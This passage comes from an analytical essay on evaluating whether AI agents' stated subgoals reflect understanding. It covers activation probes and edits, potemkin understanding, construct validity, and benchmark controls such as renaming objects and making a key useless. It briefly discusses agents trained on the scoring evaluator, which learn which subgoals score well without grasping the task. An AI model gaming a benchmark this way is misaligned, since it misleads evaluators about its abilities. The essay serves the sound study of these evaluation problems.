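A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a model that judged statements true or false, and found that many of the internal features a probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers.

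Activations can also affect a model's output when probes can read little from them, so an evaluator whose probe finds nothing can't conclude that the activations have no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping an object's activations changed the model's count, although probes could read little about the count from them.

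In both grid studies, researchers tried to change the agent's move by editing activations. Okcu and colleagues shifted the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens in a direction associated with a particular move. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as shifting them in a random direction. Replacing those activations with ones from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Arghal and colleagues never changed the move in 456 attempts when they edited a single layer, but always changed it when they edited all layers at once.

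This may explain why changing the text worked so much better. A new sentence changes the processing in every layer after the input, while an edit to one layer leaves the other layers' information about the original text in place. The failed edits are therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information in the edited layer, and Okcu and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

### Why text governs the move here but not the car

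Inserting one sentence could change the grid agent's move, but when Song and colleagues replaced their driving model's stated decision, its score barely changed. Both models had to give their answer, a move or a path, immediately after the altered text, so being forced to answer doesn't explain the difference. Several other explanations are possible, but none of these studies tested them one at a time.

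The most plausible explanation is that the car's speed and recent path were a better guide to the driving model's next action than its stated decision. The grid agent's prompt contains no past moves, and the agent has to work out a route to choose its next one. Trinh and colleagues' findings on robots partly support this explanation, since reasoning had the most influence where the camera image didn't reveal the task. But Song and colleagues replaced the stated decision only in the model that had all the motion data, and not in the versions without it, where the text might have mattered more.

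Task difficulty may contribute. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into Gemma 2 9B's reasoning and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Predicting a car's path from its motion is presumably easy for a trained model, and finding a route through a maze is harder for gpt-oss-20b. However, difficulty had a weaker effect in a model trained to reason at length, as gpt-oss-20b is, and Jia and Mu did not test grids or driving.

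Training may also explain the difference, since the driving model learned to imitate explanations written in hindsight and the grid agent did not. But training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, which Song and colleagues did not train for driving, also described the scene correctly and then planned a path that followed false motion data.

The grid agent's reasoning can also contain the exact word it has to output, while a driving agent has to convert "turn left" into a series of positions and velocities. The probabilities of the grid agent's four moves can reveal smaller shifts than a driving score can. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of agent on the same measure.

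A newer driving study, *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that text and path have to be connected deliberately. The researchers had a vision-language model list facts about the road, such as the state of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. They gave these facts to two learned components of a driving system and found no detectable benefit. They then added a fixed rule that discards any planned path that contradicts a stated fact, so that each intervention could be traced to a fact. The rule raised the score on a difficult test by 2.4 points, but it was only 2.0 points better than changing the path in the same scenes without consulting the facts, and that margin could be chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

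The explanation based on a better source would be the easiest to test in the grid. Researchers could train the model on prompts that include a list of recent moves that nearly always predicts the next one, then transplant the reasoning again. If the model followed the list instead of the transplanted reasoning, it would have learned the driving model's shortcut in a setting where the best move is known for every square.

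## What a good stated subgoal shows about understanding

Suppose the agent at the locked door writes "pick up the key", and a program confirms that the subgoal is valid. An evaluator may want to conclude that the agent understands its task. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The score measures whether the stated subgoals are valid.
2. The agent did not get the subgoal by copying the prompt or reciting a familiar script.
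3. The agent still states valid subgoals when the task changes.
4. The agent uses the subgoal when it acts.

A score on a fixed set of tasks supports only the first premise, and supports it less well if a search program fills in missing steps. The experiments that edited an agent's text provide evidence about the fourth, and their results differed greatly between agents. The second and third premises need separate tests.

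### Two meanings of "understanding"

On a behavioural reading, an agent understands locked doors if it handles them correctly in a wide enough range of situations. It fetches the key when the door is locked, leaves the key alone when the door is open, and looks for another key when the first doesn't fit. Premise 2 then adds little to premise 3. A memorised script would count as understanding if it gave the right answer in all these situations, and otherwise it would fail when the task changed. Premise 4 matters only if the claim covers what the agent does as well as what it writes.

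The other reading requires the agent to have an internal model of the situation, which represents where the key is and what it opens, and to derive its subgoals from that model. The first three premises are then evidence for understanding, not part of its definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains why continued success when the situation changes is good evidence of such a model. Its example is Maha, who navigates a city using a rule about right turns. She does much worse if one of the turns is blocked or she is in another city. A rule of thumb can't explain success under such changes, so an internal model becomes the better explanation.

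*Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a case like that of the locked door. An agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it always starts on the same square, near the key, so it has the key by the time it is partway to the door. It can therefore learn to treat its position as a sign that it has the key. If it starts next to the door, it tries to open the door without the key. If this agent had also written "I have the key, so I will open the door", the sentence would have been true in every training run.

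On the second reading, premise 4 is neither necessary nor sufficient for an internal model. An internal model may guide a robot's arm directly, so deleting the stated subgoal would not change what the robot does. Another agent may follow a subgoal it merely copied from the prompt. But if premise 4 is false, the stated subgoal is a poor guide to why the agent acted.

### What the score is good for

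The first premise is often enough for an evaluator who only wants to know why an agent fails. If the plan is valid but the robot drops the cup, that suggests a problem with the arm, as in SayCan's failures with drawers. An invalid plan can show which precondition the agent missed, such as that the container must be open before the agent can take out the onion. A program can also reject an invalid plan before the robot moves, which matters more in a kitchen than in a grid world.

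Scoring subgoals also credits partial success in episodes that fail overall. An agent that achieved each of seven subgoals 80% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 21% of tasks. The household benchmark *ALFRED* (2019) averages 7.5 subgoals per task, and its agents rarely finished a whole task, so the researchers also made the agent follow an expert's actions up to a certain point and tested it on the next subgoal alone.

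Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, turned this idea into a formula for mazes. If $d(s)$ is the smallest number of actions that still separates state $s$ from the goal, an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ scores

$$p = 1 - \frac{d(s_T)}{d(s_0)}.$$

The locked-door grid takes thirteen actions to solve, four of them to get the key. An agent that gets the key and then stops has nine left, so it scores 1 − 9/13 = 0.31 instead of zero.

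This measure credits what the agent achieved, and a stated subgoal can also show what it was trying to achieve. In 105 of Guruprasad and colleagues' 150 episodes, the maze had a switch that opens a gate. The three models solved none of these, although an agent stood on a working switch in 38 of them. The researchers conclude that the models never discovered what switches do. But an agent has to stand on a switch to flip it, whereas it can open a door from the next square. Some of the 115 "toggle" commands that changed nothing may have been attempts to flip a switch from the wrong square. If the agent had written "flip the switch to open the gate" beforehand, the evaluator could have told the two explanations apart.

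### Potemkin understanding

When a person says "I need the key because the door is locked", we rightly take it as a sign of understanding. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) warns against making the same inference about language models, which it calls the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why the inference works for people and may fail for models.

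They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ that only a person with the correct interpretation can answer:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

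Keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, a model may answer every question in the keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

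The stock-phrase model in the key-and-door example can explain why a locked door needs a key, but it also fetches a key when the door is open. A person who could give that explanation probably wouldn't do that.

To measure how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write their own and edit given ones. These are the "potemkin rates", which count mistakes only on concepts that the model had defined correctly:

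| Task | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 |
| Write an example | 0.40 |
| Edit an example | 0.40 |

The first figure is double the models' error rate for classification, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that guessing would score 1. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

They also had models write an example and later judge whether it was one. The judgments often conflicted with the examples, with scores (again doubled) from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In a third test, models made up questions about a concept, answered them, and graded their own answers. The grades were wrong in about 31% of cases, a doubled rate of 0.62. The researchers regard this as a lower bound because a model may also approve a wrong answer.

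These results are good evidence that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, but weaker evidence that the models lacked understanding. Under the formal definition, a single wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^*$, and even a person who can define a Shakespearean sonnet may misjudge a line's metre. Mancoridis and colleagues address this objection with examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, rather than with human scores. All the models they tested are also old now.

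*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) suggests that models don't always examine even the definitions closely. Researchers altered definitions of technical terms, for instance by leaving out a necessary phrase, and 69 of the false versions were accepted by every model. Sometimes a model noticed the problem while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

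### Construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity, a long-standing term in psychology, as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. Its 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as a definition of "understanding" surely would be.

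The two most important kinds of evidence for stated subgoals are convergent validity, which means that scores on different tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity, which means that those scores don't depend on other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these as the core of the original idea of construct validity.

In the BEHAVIOR results from *Embodied Agent Interface*, o1-preview did much worse at writing subgoals than at writing actions. The scores should be closer if both tests measure planning, and if they measure different abilities, neither score alone can stand for understanding. A model also loses marks for writing a sensible plan in broken JSON, even though the mistake isn't in the planning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries, much as Demirhan and Zadrozny did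 in their competition entry.

### Five weak points and their controls

Most of the weaknesses below can make a score too high, but scoring against only one of several valid plans makes it too low.

| Weakness | Example in the grid | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The wording gives the steps away | The prompt tells the agent to fetch the key before trying the door | State the rule but not the step |
| Several plans are valid | Two keys fit, and the reference plan uses the other one | Accept any plan that reaches the ball |
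| The search program helps | The agent writes only `holding(ball)`, and the search finds the key | Ask for the next action in the same grid |
| The script is familiar | The agent mentions a key because games with doors have keys | Rename the objects, make the key useless, or compare with a template |
| The agent has trained on the score | It has learned from error logs to put the key before the door | Move the key, then change the rules |

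Hints in a prompt don't always help. On 15 practice mazes, the three models Guruprasad and colleagues tested solved 25 of 45 episodes when the prompt explained how each mechanism works and 27 when it left this out. An evaluator should measure a hint's effect before attributing a high score to it.

### Renaming the objects

Renaming the key a "blicket" and the door a "dax" prevents an agent from relying on what it has read about keys. The prompt then has to state the rule, because nobody could guess it. For example, "A dax opens only for an agent that holds a blicket" gives the condition but leaves the agent to work out that it must get a blicket first.

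In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced progressively more of the names in 40 block-stacking problems with meaningless tokens, while keeping the problems and their shortest solutions the same. Qwen 2.5-72B produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with ordinary names and 40.0% when all the names were replaced. The model clearly relied on the names. But the extra failures came from malformed or impossible actions, and some may have happened only because strange words are hard to keep track of.

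Newer models depend less on names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every name in 360 planning tasks with random strings. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, which is about as many as one of the best conventional planners solved.

The control is imperfect because a model can recognise a familiar puzzle under new names. Gemini's reasoning often identified four of the eight types of task, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, from their structure alone. But recognition doesn't seem to explain Gemini's success, since the model lost seven tasks overall on the four types it recognised and seven on the four it never recognised.

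### Moving the key and making it useless

Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated their grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes made no significant difference to how well gpt-oss-20b moved, but the model sometimes fetched the key when there was no door to open. An evaluator who had only rotated the grids would have overrated the agent, because rotation tests whether it depends on a particular layout, and a useless key is needed to test whether it knows what the key is for. The stock-phrase model would also pass the rotation test and fail the useless-key test.

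*EvoBelief* (2026) goes further by breaking the familiar rule that a key opens the door of the same colour. In its grids, the red key matches the door but never opens it. A blue key works for the first twenty episodes, then a green one does, with no announcement of the change. An agent that only repeats what it knows about games will keep writing "pick up the red key". To succeed, it has to learn from what happens which key works, and update that belief after the switch.

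Changing the environment's rules is also the best control for training on the score. *TGPO* (2026) trains a robot planner with verifiable subgoals, and the winners of the 2025 competition used the benchmark's evaluator in training. If the door is changed to open only for an agent with empty hands, a planner that has learned only which subgoals score well will still fetch the key.

### A template as the baseline

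Household tasks often follow a pattern. *FILM* (2021) presents a system for ALFRED that sorts each instruction into one of seven types and fills in a fixed template for that type. For "clean and place", the template is to pick up the object, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and off, pick the object up again and put it where it belongs. *DialFRED* (2022) explains that this works because ALFRED tasks of the same type need very similar subgoals, so a model can do well by recognising the type alone.

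The template "pick up the key, open the door, pick up the ___", with the last word copied from the instruction, would get full marks on every grid with one locked door and one key, even though it contains no model of any particular grid. Evaluators should run a similar template as a baseline on every subgoal benchmark, because an agent that scores no higher has given no evidence for premise 2.

### Scoring the statement and the action

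Earlier evaluations often compared a plan with a single reference. *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models* (2022), for example, checked whether a model's best guesses included the reference plan, though it also ran agents in a simulator. This comparison penalises an agent that picks a different key from the one in the reference. Running the plan avoids this problem, but the result then depends partly on the search program's help again.

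Asking about the same situation in several ways avoids relying on either method alone. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, gave models a frozen moment from a task and asked separately for facts about it, the next subgoal and the next action. Most of the models were fast ones that choose from a list of options without writing anything. On 644 household states from ALFWorld, three of the systems scored as follows:

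| System | Correct subgoal | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 35.2% | 95.3% |
| Clef-27B | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| JEV | 66.8% | 71.6% |

An evaluator who saw only the first column would rank GPT-6.1 last, though it acted best by far. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that it doesn't make its decisions using the subgoals as the benchmark labels them. The labels may be part of the problem, since "fetch" and "take" were separate answers and are easy to confuse.

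JEV shows the opposite problem, since in 37% of its 183 wrong actions it had answered every question about the facts and the subgoal correctly. Each question was a separate query, so JEV wasn't ignoring its own answers, but it evidently didn't use information it could report. Adding the correct subgoal to the prompt raised its accuracy by 16.3 points, while adding the relevant facts raised it by 5.3 points.

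A wrong action after correct answers counts as a failure to decide only if the answers were enough to decide on. Suppose we ask the agent whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. It answers both questions correctly and then turns the wrong way. These answers would be the same whether the key lay to the south or to the north, and the right move would differ, so the agent may simply have misread where the key was. Li, Krishnan and Padman state the requirement formally. Let $S$ be a set of states with the same correct answers and $G(s)$ the correct actions in state $s$. The questions are sufficient if some action is correct in all of these states:

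$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

The intersection is empty with only the two questions about the key and the door. Adding a third question about the direction of the key would fix this.

JEV chose correctly in all 1,200 situations built to meet the requirement when it received the facts as a list, but in only 79% when it had to extract them from a history of events. It could still answer questions about those facts almost perfectly, so its errors came from combining facts that it could report one at a time.

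### When a failed action is not a lack of understanding

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when it has to show that knowledge (performance). For example, babies apparently know that objects fall, because they stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them an object that floats without support. Yet they drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, apparently because they have poor control of their hands.

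The agent that confuses left and right may be in a similar position. Poor visual perception can also hide knowledge. On the practice mazes, Guruprasad and colleagues' models solved 27 of 45 episodes when they received the current state as both a picture and text, but 5 when they received only the picture.

Performance can also exceed competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. It criticizes researchers for applying the distinction between performance and competence to language models almost only to discount their successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a single failure or success on a test doesn't prove that a capacity is absent or present.

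This reply risks excusing any failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we may keep crediting a system with an ability after it fails only if we have a better explanation for the failure than that the system lacks the ability. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" meets this condition because it receives the word in chunks rather than as individual letters.

The evaluator can test the proposed excuse for an agent's failure by removing the obstacle. In Firestone's second example, chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim to sign. He learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language itself.

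A correct subgoal followed by a wrong action could come from an agent like the babies or from one with potemkin understanding. To tell them apart in the grid, the evaluator can have the agent name the square it wants to reach and let a program steer it there. If the agent then gets the key, opens the door and reaches the ball, its trouble was steering. If it writes "pick up the key" but names a square with no key, even when the prompt lists where everything is, steering doesn't explain the error, and the stated subgoal is more likely to be a stock phrase.
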